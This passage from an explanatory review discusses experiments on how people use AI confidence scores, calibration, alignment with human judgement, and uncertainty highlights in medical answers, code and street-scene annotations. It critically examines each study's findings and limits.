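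The 40% is a poor estimate of how often experts in general would be misled. Even if the 30 responses were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 58%, and they weren't independent, because they came from five people judging six images. Two experts who accepted all six wrong predictions would produce the 40% by themselves, even if the other three made no mistakes. Because nobody judged the cells without seeing the scores, the study also can't show what effect, if any, the scores had on over-reliance.

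The explanations tended to help when the score was already a good guide to whether the prediction was correct. Experts became more confident in correct predictions and less confident in wrong predictions that had high uncertainty. Results were mixed for wrong predictions made with high confidence, and in four of the 15 responses the expert became more confident in the wrong answer. In all four, the expert said that the explanation matched their own doubts about the image. They apparently trusted the model's answer because it had identified what made the image difficult, but a model can identify the confusing part of a cell and still misclassify the cell.

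### What training adds to a score

An experienced doctor has evidence that doesn't come from the model. A radiologist who can recognize a harmless cyst has a reason to reject the label "malignant", whatever percentage is shown beside it, while a novice has only the percentage to go on. This would explain why experience mattered little in the mammography experiment when the suggestions were right, but a lot when they were wrong.

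It also shows doctors which mistakes to expect. In one of Wang's examples, the model misclassified an immature granulocyte, a white blood cell that is still developing. The explanation highlighted the cell's indented nucleus, which is typical of an immature granulocyte and unusual for a neutrophil, a mature white blood cell. Only someone who knows how the two cells differ can use the highlighted nucleus to correct the label.

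In *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, 389 dermatologists and 459 primary care physicians were each, as a group, four percentage points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin. AI support raised both groups' accuracy by more than a third in relative terms, but it widened the gap between skin tones among the primary care physicians. Perhaps these physicians were less able to judge the AI's suggestions on skin they knew less well, though the overall figures can't confirm this.

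HealthExec, a trade publication, quotes Tschandl and colleagues as advising experts to ignore AI support, or not use it at all, when they are confident in their first diagnosis. Suppose a dermatologist is right on 90% of the cases she feels sure about, the AI is right on 80% of them, and their errors are independent. In 100 such cases, she alone is right in 18 and the AI alone is right in 8, so she should keep her diagnosis when they disagree.

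But that calculation treats all the AI's answers alike. Suppose its scores are well calibrated and it gives 98% to one group of these cases. In 100 cases from that group, she alone is right in about 2 and the AI alone in about 10, so when they disagree she would do better to look again, or even switch to the AI's answer. Ignoring the AI whenever she feels sure is sensible if she sees only a label, but it discards useful information if she also sees a good confidence score.

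Low scores may be more useful in a clinic than in these experiments. A clinician given only an ultrasound image and a low score can look at the image for longer, but cannot get more information. With a patient present, she can ask questions, repeat the scan or order a biopsy. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that wrongly predicted lung cancer in a 71-year-old man, with an uncertainty of 0.916. Just over half of that uncertainty came from the entry "Smoker: yes". An oncologist who saw the breakdown said that doctors needed to know how much the man smoked, not just whether he did.

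## Confidence scores that are wrong

Wrong suggestions misled the clinicians described in the last section. A wrong confidence score can also do harm, even when the labels are no less accurate than before. The experiment with green shading couldn't test this because its worst calibrated classifier was also its least accurate. To test for this harm, researchers have to keep accuracy fixed and change only the scores.

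### The same accuracy with different percentages

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested miscalibrated confidence scores by asking 126 participants to identify photographs of New York, Chicago and San Francisco. Participants named the city, saw an AI system's answer with its confidence shown as a percentage and a coloured bar, and then answered again. The researchers had scripted the system's answers so that 70% were right in every group. The confidence scores averaged 60% in the underconfident group, 70% in the calibrated group and 80% in the overconfident group, with individual scores within 15 points of their group's average.

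"Calibrated" is a loose term here, meaning only that the average score matched the accuracy. A system that gave 85% to every wrong answer and about 64% to every right one would also count as calibrated.

Participants judged ten photographs, answered a survey about the system and then judged 30 more. They never learned the right answers. In the survey, only 12 of the 42 people shown underconfident scores and 11 of the 42 shown overconfident scores recognised them as such. Random guessing among the three options would have produced about 14 correct answers in each group. Most people in both groups thought the scores were accurate.

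The participants could hardly have known that the scores were wrong, since they had only their own answers to compare with the system's. The same was true of the volunteers in the simulated face search, who saw scores assigned at random. Even feedback on ten photographs would not have been enough, because a system whose 80% scores are accurate will still get seven or fewer out of ten right about a third of the time. It takes more than 80 photographs before a ten-point gap is two standard errors wide.

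The scores changed what people did, even though people noticed nothing wrong with the scores. The published "disuse" rates are hard to interpret because they include photographs that the participant had already labelled correctly and had no reason to relabel. The table converts the rates into answers per participant, assuming that people corrected their mistakes by switching to the system's answer.

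| Last 30 photographs | Underconfident | Calibrated | Overconfident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched when they disagreed with the system | 40% | 57% | 70% |
| Mistakes corrected (derived) | 3.5 | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| Right answers given up (derived) | 1.5 | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| Net gain in right answers | 2.0 | 3.6 | 2.2 |

Overconfident and underconfident scores both significantly reduced the benefit of the advice. With overconfident scores, people corrected no more of their mistakes than with calibrated ones, but they gave up more of their right answers. With underconfident scores, they missed chances to correct their mistakes.

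A simple rule could produce this pattern. Suppose a participant switches to the system's answer whenever its score is at least 65%. If the calibrated system gives 60% to a wrong answer and 70% to a right one, she switches only to the right one. If both scores are ten points higher, she switches to both answers, and if both are ten points lower, she switches to neither.

People working alone were right on about 65% of these photographs. If the groups started at that level, the group shown calibrated scores finished at about 77% and the other two at about 72%. The system alone was right on 70%, so the bad scores removed most of the advantage those two groups would have had over simply copying it.

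### Mistakes that people can see

Bad scores are much easier to notice when the labels are easy to check. Two papers from the 2025 Hawaii International Conference on System Sciences used photographs of cats and dogs. Participants saw 15 labelled photographs at a time and had 15 to 18 seconds to correct the wrong labels. A green border marked a confidence score of 80% or more, and a yellow border marked a lower one.

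In *Exploring User Evaluations of Machine Learning Models*, Meyers, Murry and colleagues compared how 130 participants judged two classifiers. One showed high confidence whether or not it was right, and the other's confidence matched its accuracy better. When participants later described the classifier in their own words, comments that it was accurate when confident were more than four times as common for the better calibrated one. One person estimated that green labels were right about 95% of the time and yellow ones wrong about 95% of the time.

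These are counts of themes in written answers, without significance tests. Still, it makes sense that people who can recognize a dog will notice a green border around a dog labelled "cat". People who don't know Chicago can't check the model's answer this way, and they are also the most likely to need the score.

In *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*, Harris, Capiola and colleagues tested whether the type of mistake matters. In each round, the classifier mislabelled five of the 15 photographs, and all five had yellow borders. Half of the 130 participants saw it mislabel cats and dogs, while the others saw it mislabel animals it had never learned to name, such as squirrels. An ordinary classifier may well call a squirrel a cat with high confidence, but engineers can reduce this problem by including unfamiliar images in the training.

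| | Mislabelled cats and dogs | Mislabelled other animals |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected, out of 5 per round | 4.57 | 4.25 |
| Seconds per correction | 9.6 | 9.1 |
| Felt they understood the classifier (1 to 5) | 2.85 | 3.18 |

People felt they understood the classifier better when it failed on squirrels, but they corrected fewer of its mistakes. Harris and colleagues suggest that the predictable warnings made people complacent, though they also say the small difference in corrections may be due to chance.

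People evidently don't always use accurate warnings. In both groups, some participants missed wrong labels that had a yellow border. Others checked every photograph instead of relying on the borders, and one of them said this defeated the purpose of the algorithm.

### Warning people about the scores

If people can't notice bad scores for themselves, telling them might help. Li and colleagues tested this in a second experiment with another 126 people. Participants read a statement that the system was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. For the first ten photographs, they learned after each one whether their final answer was right, and after all ten they saw how accurate they and the system had been. They then judged 30 photographs without feedback, as in the first experiment.

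About three-quarters of the people shown wrong confidence scores now identified the problem correctly, but this is less impressive because they had read the answer before they started.

| Last 30 photographs, after warning and feedback | Underconfident | Calibrated | Overconfident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched when they disagreed with the system | 45% | 59% | 46% |
| Mistakes corrected (derived) | 4.1 | 5.7 | 4.1 |
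| Right answers given up (derived) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Net gain in right answers | 2.1 | 3.8 | 2.4 |

With the overconfident system, participants who had the help gave up about half as many right answers as those without it (1.7 instead of 3.5). But they also corrected fewer of their own mistakes (4.1 instead of 5.6), so their net gain was almost the same. With the underconfident system, the help made no significant difference to any of these results, although people who know the scores are too low should follow the system more.

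We would expect this trade between errors if a warning makes people warier without improving their sensitivity, since knowing that the scores run high doesn't help anyone identify which answers are wrong. The best response would be to subtract ten points from every score and then decide as usual. Participants seem instead to have lowered their opinion of the whole system. On a scale from 1 to 7, their trust in its predictions was lower than in the first experiment (4.4 instead of 5.2 for the overconfident system, and 4.4 instead of 5.0 for the underconfident one), although its accuracy was still 70%. Li and colleagues suggest that people judge a system as they would a colleague, taking overconfidence for arrogance and underconfidence for a lack of skill.

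The example used to explain overconfidence may have contributed. It described a system that claims 90% confidence but is right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one. Someone who took the example literally would have read 80% as 60% and rejected answers worth accepting. But this can't explain the other group's behaviour, because their example described a system that was right far more often than it claimed.

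The experiment can't isolate the effect of the warning, because it came with feedback. Feedback alone probably wasn't what deterred people, since the calibrated group also received it and behaved much as before. The comparison is also between two successive experiments, not between randomly assigned groups. In any case, a designer who knows that the scores are ten points too high can correct them instead of leaving users to do it.

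### Five confidently wrong answers

Users who do learn the right answers will eventually see a wrong answer marked 95% confident. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) studied how users respond to such mistakes in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*. Participants saw 60 questions with answers and confidence scores from a simulated AI system. They judged whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement and then learned the result. The questions had fictional premises, so participants couldn't know or look up the answers and had to rely almost entirely on the confidence score.

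The control group saw scores that the paper calls calibrated. Right answers scored between 45% and 85%, and wrong ones between 20% and 55%. By the usual definition these scores are badly calibrated, because every answer above 55% was right and every answer below 45% was wrong. But they separated right answers from wrong ones so well that someone who accepted everything above 45% would have judged about 91% of the answers correctly, and the control group came close to that rate. People can evidently learn to use badly calibrated scores if the scores are informative and feedback is immediate.

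Other groups saw ten ordinary questions, then a run of wrong answers with confidence scores between 70% and 100%, and then ordinary questions until the end.

| Confidently wrong answers | Average bet, up to question 40 | Average bet, after question 40 | Judged correctly, up to question 40 | Judged correctly, after question 40 | Later earnings per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% | 5.3¢ |
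| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 87% | 88% | 4.8¢ |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 84% | 82% | 5.0¢ |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% | 4.0¢ |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 80% | 86% | 3.7¢ |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% | 2.9¢ |

A single bad answer had no significant effect on bets. After five bad answers, people bet about 1.4 cents less per question, and their bets had not recovered when the game ended 45 questions later. Their judgement did recover, and in the last 20 questions they judged 90% of the answers correctly, about the same as the control group.

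Dhuliawala and colleagues treat the bet as a measure of trust in the system. It is closer to a measure of how sure people were that they could interpret the scores, because participants could also bet 10 cents that an answer was wrong. On this reading, people learned from the bad answers that a high score might mean nothing. Their caution cost them money, but it wasn't foolish, because they couldn't know that the bad run was over.

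Right answers with very low scores (10% to 40%) lowered bets less than confidently wrong ones did, but they reduced later earnings nearly as much, to 4.2 cents per question. When the confidently wrong answers were all in one subject, either mathematics or trivia, bets fell by about 0.9 cents on questions in that subject and about 0.5 cents on questions in the other.

The average session lasted less than seven minutes, so the evidence for a "long-term" loss of trust covers only a few minutes. By the next day, an app's users might have forgotten the bad answers, or they might not come back.

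### Right on average, wrong for the reader

A score can be perfectly calibrated and still mislead the person who reads it. Suppose a bird app gives "robin" a score of 70% on 100 photographs, and 70 of them show robins. The birdwatcher using it can see a red breast in half of the photographs and feels fairly sure that those show robins, but she is doubtful about the other half. Here are two ways the 70 robins might be distributed between these two halves.

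| Her own impression | App's score | Robins, aligned case | Robins, misaligned case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly sure | 70% | 45 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Doubtful | 70% | 25 of 50 | 40 of 50 |

In the aligned case, her impression adds to the score, because a robin is more likely when she is sure as well. The misaligned case could arise if the app gives too much weight to red breasts, which makes its 70% too high when the breast is visible and too low when it is hidden.

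If she wants to record only sightings that are at least 70% likely to be right, her best rule in the misaligned case is to record the birds she doubts and leave out the ones she feels sure about. Nobody would do that, so she will make bad decisions even though the score is calibrated.

The formal condition is that a label must never become less likely to be correct when the person's confidence *h* and the model's confidence *a* both rise or stay the same:

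$$P(\text{correct} \mid h, a) \le P(\text{correct} \mid h', a') \quad \text{whenever } h \le h' \text{ and } a \le a'$$

The maximum alignment error is the largest violation of this rule. In the misaligned case it is 80% − 60%, or 20 percentage points.

Corvelo Benz and Rodriguez (2023) developed this idea in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* to explain why people often struggle to judge from a confidence score when to trust a prediction. They later tested it with a card game in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025). They recruited 703 people for the study, 302 of them only to supply data for adjusting the scores.

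In each of 24 rounds, the computer drew a card from a pile of 65 red and black cards. The player saw 21 cards from the pile, guessed the colour of the drawn card and said how confident they were. The player then saw the AI's estimate of how likely the card was to be red and could revise the guess.

The researchers gave three groups the same calibrated AI but varied which cards the players saw. The first group tended to see too few red cards when the pile held more reds than the AI's score implied, and too many when it held fewer, so their cards hid the information that the AI lacked. The second group saw cards biased the other way, and the third saw a fair sample. A fourth group saw cards biased like the first group's, but the AI's scores were adjusted.

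| Cards shown | Calibration error | Maximum alignment error |
|---|---|---|
| Biased towards the AI's score | 0.036 | 0.20 |
| Biased towards the AI's original score, scores adjusted | 0.033 | 0.12 |
| Biased away from the AI's score | 0.090 | 0.10 |
| Fair sample | 0.055 | 0.06 |

Of the three groups with the original scores, the worst aligned had the lowest measured calibration error but benefited less from the AI than the other two. When players' first guess was not the pile's majority colour, those in the two better aligned groups switched to the majority colour at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the worst aligned group.

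This supports the idea that alignment matters, but the proposed mechanism may not have caused the difference. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez also calculated how well players could have done with the best rule that never treats higher confidence as a reason to doubt. The result hardly differed between groups. Players in the better aligned groups also saw the AI contradict their first guess more often, which gave them more chances to improve.

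To adjust the scores, the researchers grouped rounds by the player's own confidence and the AI's score, then replaced each score with the actual share of red cards in similar rounds. In the bird example, the app would show 60% when the birdwatcher is fairly sure and 80% when she is doubtful. In the card game, players chose the majority colour only about two percentage points more often with the adjusted scores, whether or not their first guess had been right. The evidence for this gain was strong when the first guess had been right but weak when it had been wrong.

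An app that did this would have to ask for the user's opinion before showing a score. It would also need to estimate how reliable that user's confidence is. The card-game adjustment pooled many players, but an ornithologist and a beginner who both say they are "fairly sure" need different corrections. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) also proposes that people's confidence in their own decisions may drift towards the AI's. If so, a user's stated confidence would gradually become less useful as a separate source of information.

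Alignment could also make a system easier to learn. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) considers someone who has to learn by trial and error when to follow a score. With four levels of personal confidence and 12 possible scores, there are 48 combinations, and without alignment the person may have to learn the right decision for each one separately. With perfect alignment, the best policy is a single cut-off score for each level of personal confidence, so the person has only four cut-offs to learn.

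They measure the cost of learning by regret, which is how much worse a person does over *T* decisions than someone who knew the best policy from the start. For *H* levels of personal confidence and *B* possible scores, the worst-case regret without alignment grows at least in proportion to

$$\sqrt{H \times B \times T}$$

With perfect alignment, a simple learning algorithm keeps it within a multiple of

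$$\sqrt{H \times T \times \log T}$$

The number of possible scores is no longer a factor. In tests on data from two earlier studies, including the card game, assuming perfect alignment could still help when alignment was imperfect. These results describe algorithms that are told the truth after every decision. People may learn more slowly, and participants like those in the city experiment, who got no feedback, can't learn this way.

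### The case for exaggerating

If people give good advice too little weight, a designer could compensate by overstating the advice's confidence. *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) tested this on four tasks, each with two possible answers. Participants placed a marker on a scale to show their answer and how sure they were, saw the advice on the same scale, and could then move their marker. The "AI" advice was the average response of earlier participants, and it was roughly calibrated.

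| Task | People alone | After advice | Advice alone | Moved their marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period of a painting | 64% | 76% | 90% | 52% |
| City in a photograph | 71% | 77% | 87% | 56% |
| Sarcasm in an online comment | 73% | 76% | 78% | 35% |
| Income from census data | 70% | 74% | 78% | 48% |

People left about half their responses unchanged, but they may have done so because they already agreed with the advice. Their accuracy is better evidence of stubbornness. On paintings, participants' final scores were 14 points lower than they would have been if they had copied the advice.

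Vodrahalli and colleagues used these data to train a model of how people respond to advice, then searched for the distortion that would most improve the final answers. If *s* is the original score for the recommended answer, the displayed score is

$$s' = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha A + \beta)}}, \qquad A = \ln\frac{s}{1-s}$$

The recommended answer never changes. With α = 1 and β = 0, neither does the score. With α = 1 and β = 1, a score of 60% becomes 80%, and 90% becomes 96%. (These values are only for illustration.)

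New participants, 50 per task, saw either the original or the exaggerated scores. Exaggeration raised accuracy on nearly all the tasks, and the gain was significant for American and British participants combined (p = 0.009). The British participants did only the paintings and cities tasks, where the advice was most accurate and exaggeration could therefore help most. Their accuracy rose by 8.5 points on paintings and 1.7 on cities.

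The accuracy of the advice probably explains much of why these results conflict with those of the three-city experiment. If people's errors are independent of errors in the advice, the advice on paintings is right in about 84% of disagreements, so almost anything that makes people follow it more often helps. Under the same assumption, the AI in the three-city experiment was right in about half of the disagreements and the participant in about 40%. Making people switch more often helps little there, and it does harm if the extra switches are to wrong answers.

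Stanford HAI's *Worse AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* presents the result as a benefit of "worse" AI, but the advice was no less accurate than before. In the paper itself, Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that the distorted scores can mislead users and say that the method isn't ready for practical use.

Exaggeration also removes the warning that a low score should give. With the illustrative values, a weakly supported label at 55% would appear as 77%. Users might accept more labels and be right more often overall, but they would find it harder to spot the doubtful ones. A company could also use the technique to get users to accept recommendations that benefit the company, a danger that Li and colleagues raise.

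Vodrahalli and colleagues didn't study how people's responses change as they get used to a system. Exaggerated scores produce more confidently wrong answers, which made people bet less in the question game. Some of the benefit of exaggeration could therefore disappear once users learn the outcomes. If designers think people follow a good model too seldom, it would be more honest to show them how often it has been right. In the speed-dating experiment, a model's observed record changed people's behaviour far more than its confidence percentages did.

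## Marking the uncertain parts of text, code and image annotations

A single confidence score for a whole answer doesn't show which part might be wrong. This hardly matters for a one-word answer, but a chatbot's reply may contain a dozen statements, and a program may have one wrong character in 20 lines. Some interfaces therefore mark the uncertain parts. Whether this helps depends largely on what the marks represent, and in text they often represent something other than the chance of a mistake.

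### What the probability of a word measures

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step, the model computes a raw number for every token in its vocabulary, and softmax, the function that divided 100% among the bird species, turns these numbers into probabilities. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A token's probability therefore depends on everything before it:

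$$p_t = P(\text{token}_t \mid \text{token}_1, \dots, \text{token}_{t-1})$$

A token's probability is the chance that the model would write that token at that point, not the chance that the statement is true. Suppose a chatbot writes "Robins usually lay five eggs". After "Robins", the model may have given "usually" 35%, "typically" 30% and "generally" 20%. A display that marks improbable tokens would mark "usually", although the sentence would mean the same with any of the three words. And if the model has learned a common mistake from its training text, it may give a wrong number of eggs a probability of 95%, and the display would leave that number unmarked.

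*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) points out that a model writing code has many possible names for a new variable, so any one of them gets a low probability. If a tool marks the name as uncertain, a programmer may take the mark for a sign of a bug.

A mistake can also spread beyond the marked word. Suppose a chatbot identifies a bird from a description and writes "nightingale" with a probability of 30%. The next 30 words, about the nightingale's brown back and famous song, may all have high probabilities because they fit that name. If the bird was a bluethroat, those words are wrong too.

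Long words add a further complication, because a model may write them in several tokens. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, combine the *n* tokens of a word by averaging the logarithms of their probabilities:

$$\text{uncertainty of a word} = 1 - \exp\Bigl(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i\Bigr)$$

If the model writes "night", "ing" and "ale" with probabilities of 0.20, 0.95 and 0.99, the formula gives an uncertainty of 43%. But the chance of writing the whole word was only 0.20 × 0.95 × 0.99, or 19%. The formula understates the uncertainty about the word because it averages the improbable first part with two very probable endings.

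### Marks on medical answers

Villavicencio and colleagues compared marks on single words with two coarser displays. Their 192 American participants, none of whom had a medical job, each answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions with the help of answers from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Four of the model's eight answers were wrong. Participants could open the links in the model's answers or search Google before deciding.

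A quarter of the participants saw the answers without any marks. In the token-level display, words had a red background, darker for less probable ones, and participants could set a threshold to hide the fainter marks. The relation-level display was a diagram with the main claim in the centre, arguments for and against it around the outside, and an uncertainty percentage on each. The answer-level display was a single bar for the whole answer.

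| | No marks | Words | Arguments | Whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 82.7% | 88.6% | 82.0% | 76.6% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 51.7% | 57.3% | 51.9% | 55.1% |
| Accuracy | 65.7% | 64.8% | 64.6% | 61.7% |
| d′ (derived) | 0.90 | 1.02 | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | 4.25 | 4.16 | 3.96 | 4.09 |

Participants who saw marked words agreed with the model more often than those who saw no marks (73.0% against 67.4%). Their acceptance rate was about six percentage points higher for both right and wrong answers. Because there were equal numbers of each, the two changes cancelled out and accuracy stayed the same. The small rise in d′ is unreliable, because it almost disappears when d′ is calculated from the slightly different acceptance rates in the paper's results table.

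If the model were right 80% of the time, the same acceptance rates would make people 79% accurate with marked words and 76% without. The marks would look helpful, but only because people would copy a good model more often, and copying it every time would make them 80% accurate.

Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that marks on words reassure people. This seems plausible because most words in fluent text are easy to predict, so a wrong answer may have only a few red words. Readers could easily assume that the unmarked words had been checked. They also couldn't tell whether a word was red because the model's probabilities were split between two facts or between two phrasings. Some participants found that the marks guided their attention, while others called them "visual noise". The experiment didn't test whether reassurance caused the extra agreement.

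Participants who saw the diagram of arguments checked the answers less often. They opened links on 32% of questions and searched the web on 25%, compared with 56% and 34% for participants who saw no marks. Elsewhere the paper gives much lower rates of link-opening for the diagram, so the size of the drop in link-opening is uncertain. Participants who saw the diagram also said more often that they had relied on the AI. One explained that the tool had already summarized all the key information.

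A single model wrote the diagram's claim, the arguments on both sides and the percentage on each. The diagram therefore isn't the result of an investigation, though it looks like one, and reading it is no substitute for checking a medical website. The highlighted sentences in the medical-topic experiment had a similar weakness, because they came from the classifier that had chosen the label.

Although people who saw the diagram checked less, they were about as accurate as people who saw no marks, perhaps because searching didn't help much with such hard questions. One participant reported verifying everything carefully but got half the answers wrong. People who saw the diagram also targeted their searches better, searching the web on 34% of the questions the model got wrong and 16% of those it got right, a significant difference that didn't appear without marks.

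The displays differed in layout and in the source of their numbers as well as in level of detail, so the result doesn't establish that finer marks are worse than coarse ones. The word marks used token probabilities, while the other displays used percentages that the model generated when prompted. Villavicencio and colleagues defend this difference as realistic because each level of detail calls for its own method. Marking the doubtful statements in ordinary text, with scores from a single method, might have given a different result.

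### Two ways to highlight code

Unlike most readers of medical answers, programmers can change the doubtful part and see whether the result works. Vasconcelos and colleagues recruited 30 programmers from a large technology company and gave each three short Python exercises. Each exercise came with a solution containing errors, written by Codex, an OpenAI model of the time. Participants had ten minutes to repair each solution and could run tests whenever they liked.

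Each participant worked once without highlights, once with highlights on tokens that Codex had been unlikely to write, and once with highlights on tokens that programmers were likely to edit. To choose the edit highlights, the researchers had first asked nine other programmers to repair the same solutions, six per exercise, and then marked every token that at least four of the six had changed. Each method highlighted roughly 200 characters of code across the three exercises.

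The two methods marked different parts of the code. One exercise asked for a number in base 7, and Codex's solution wrongly added a zero to the end of every result. The edit highlights marked only that zero. The probability highlights marked correct words such as "class", "if" and "return", where Codex could have continued in some other way. In another exercise, the probability highlights missed a wrong function name and a keyword that doesn't exist in Python.

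| | No highlights | Improbable tokens | Tokens likely to need editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per exercise | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Highlighted tokens changed | – | 26% | 65% |
| Other tokens changed | 21% | 19% | 13% |
| Usefulness of highlights (1 to 7) | – | 2.93 | 3.92 |

Programmers finished about a minute sooner with the edit highlights than with the probability highlights (p < 0.01). They were also 40 seconds faster with the edit highlights than with no highlights, but that difference was not quite statistically significant. The share of tests passed was 50% with the edit highlights, against 38% and 30% in the other two conditions, but with 30 people these differences could be due to chance (p = 0.145). The probability highlights were no better than no highlights on any measure.

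A programmer repairing code wants to know what to change. An edit probability estimates this directly, while a token probability shows only how many other ways the model could have continued. A token can therefore have a low probability but need no edit, like the correct "return", or have a high probability but need one, like the fictitious keyword.

The edit highlights were close to an answer key, though, because they came from people who had already repaired the same code. A real tool would have to predict edits to code that nobody has repaired yet, perhaps from records of what programmers changed in similar code, and it would make mistakes. The experiment therefore shows what well-placed highlights can do but doesn't establish what a product could achieve today. The 65% in the table also partly reflects how accurate the highlights were, because programmers would have had to change many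 of those tokens anyway.

Even highlights based on an answer key can miss errors. In the base 7 exercise, deleting the highlighted zero made the program pass every test, but it still failed in one rare case the tests didn't cover. Someone who treats the unhighlighted code as correct will miss that bug.

In interviews afterwards, participants strongly preferred shading to exact probabilities, which they thought might distract them. Many also wanted to know why a token was highlighted. Microsoft's *Visual uncertainty highlighting*, a page of design guidance, uses the edit highlights as an example of showing users how well a system does its job. It also warns that measures against over-reliance can backfire and tells designers to test them with real users.

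### Coloured boxes on street scenes

Marking uncertainty has worked most clearly in image annotation. Companies that develop self-driving cars need large numbers of street photographs with a tight box around every car, cyclist and pedestrian. An object detector, a model that finds and labels objects, usually draws the boxes first, and people then correct them. The detector may assign 99% confidence to the label "car" and still put the box in the wrong place, so the label's score doesn't help people judge the box's position.

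In *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention*, Kassem Sbeyti, Holstein and colleagues (2026) used a detector that estimates a separate uncertainty for each of a box's four edges. They averaged the four and coloured the whole border on a scale from blue (certain) to red (uncertain), so the colour showed people which box to check but not which edge. 120 people each corrected the boxes on 15 street photographs. Half saw coloured borders and were told to pay special attention to the red ones, and the other half saw ordinary borders.

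The researchers scored each box by comparing it with one they had carefully drawn themselves:

$$\text{overlap score} = \frac{\text{area inside both boxes}}{\text{area inside at least one of them}}$$

If a box is 100 pixels wide and sits 7 pixels too far to the left, it shares 93 pixels of width with the correct box out of a combined 107. This gives a score of 86.9%, which is also the detector's average.

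| | Average overlap score | Seconds per photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 86.9% | – |
| People, ordinary borders | 88.3% | 26.7 |
| People, coloured borders | 89.0% | 24.8 |

People with coloured borders did better by 0.7 points (p = 0.03) and took 7% less time. The gain is small, less than half a pixel for the box in the example. But people with ordinary borders improved on the detector by only 1.4 points, so the colours increased that improvement by about half.

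The gain in speed is less certain. It is significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.045) but not in a two-sided one (p = 0.086). The gain in quality also shrinks to 0.4 points and is no longer significant when the analysis adjusts for the initial quality of the detector's boxes. Both gains are more robust on the two-thirds of photographs with the most uncertain boxes. The easy photographs showed no clear benefit, which makes sense because they contained few bad boxes.

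Records of which boxes people edited help explain the improvement. With ordinary borders, people were less likely to edit a box when the detector was uncertain about it, but with coloured borders they were more likely to. They apparently saved time on the blue boxes and used some of it on the red ones.

However, people edited low-uncertainty boxes less often when they were blue, so a badly placed blue box was more likely to escape correction. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues had adjusted the detector's uncertainties to match its actual errors. With a poorly calibrated detector, the colours could lead people to check the wrong boxes. The researchers suggest occasionally asking people to review blue boxes as well.

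Marks worked here but not on the medical answers partly because people could see the fault for themselves. A person looking at a red box can see that it cuts off a car's bumper and drag the edge outwards, without needing a website or specialist knowledge. But a reader who sees a red word in an answer about listeria has to find out elsewhere whether the word is wrong and what the right one would be.

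The code experiment suggests that this isn't enough on its own, because programmers could edit every token and test the result, yet the probability highlights didn't help them. The marks also have to measure the fault that the person is trying to correct. The coloured borders did this because they showed uncertainty about a box's position, which was what people were adjusting. The edit highlights also did this, but token probabilities didn't, either for code or for medical answers.

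### Confidence in words

Most chatbots don't mark the uncertain parts of their answers, so users have to judge an answer from its wording, which may sound equally assured whether the model's confidence is high or low. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much information is lost this way. In the study, 301 people estimated how likely a model's answers were to be right. The models, all now old, were GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, which answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o-mini, which answered trivia questions.

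Participants saw the model's answer and an explanation but not its confidence score, which the researchers calculated from token probabilities. Token probabilities are better suited to this than to marking words in running text. On multiple-choice questions, the only possible tokens are A, B, C and D, so a low probability means doubt about the answer, not about how to word it. For trivia questions, the researchers asked the model whether its proposed answer was true or false and used the probability of "true" as the score.

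The comparison between people and models used the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| | Model's score | People's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, exam questions | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, exam questions | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o-mini, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' scores contained a fair amount of information about which answers were right, but very little of it reached the users. On the exam questions, people also overestimated the models' accuracy.

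In a second set of experiments, the researchers had the models begin their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", regardless of the actual score. People's estimates followed the wording closely. They also rose with the length of the explanation, although longer explanations didn't help people distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only a statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]", a difference that could be due to chance.

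Steyvers and colleagues then reused their existing data to estimate what would happen if the wording matched the score. Different people had seen the same question with different wordings, so the researchers kept only the ratings where the two matched, for example where a low score had come with "I am not sure". In this selection, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

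But their own answers to the exam questions were no more accurate. Participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right 39% of the time. Knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't give people a better one, as the income experiment also showed. The warning would be more useful to someone who could look the answer up or leave the question blank.

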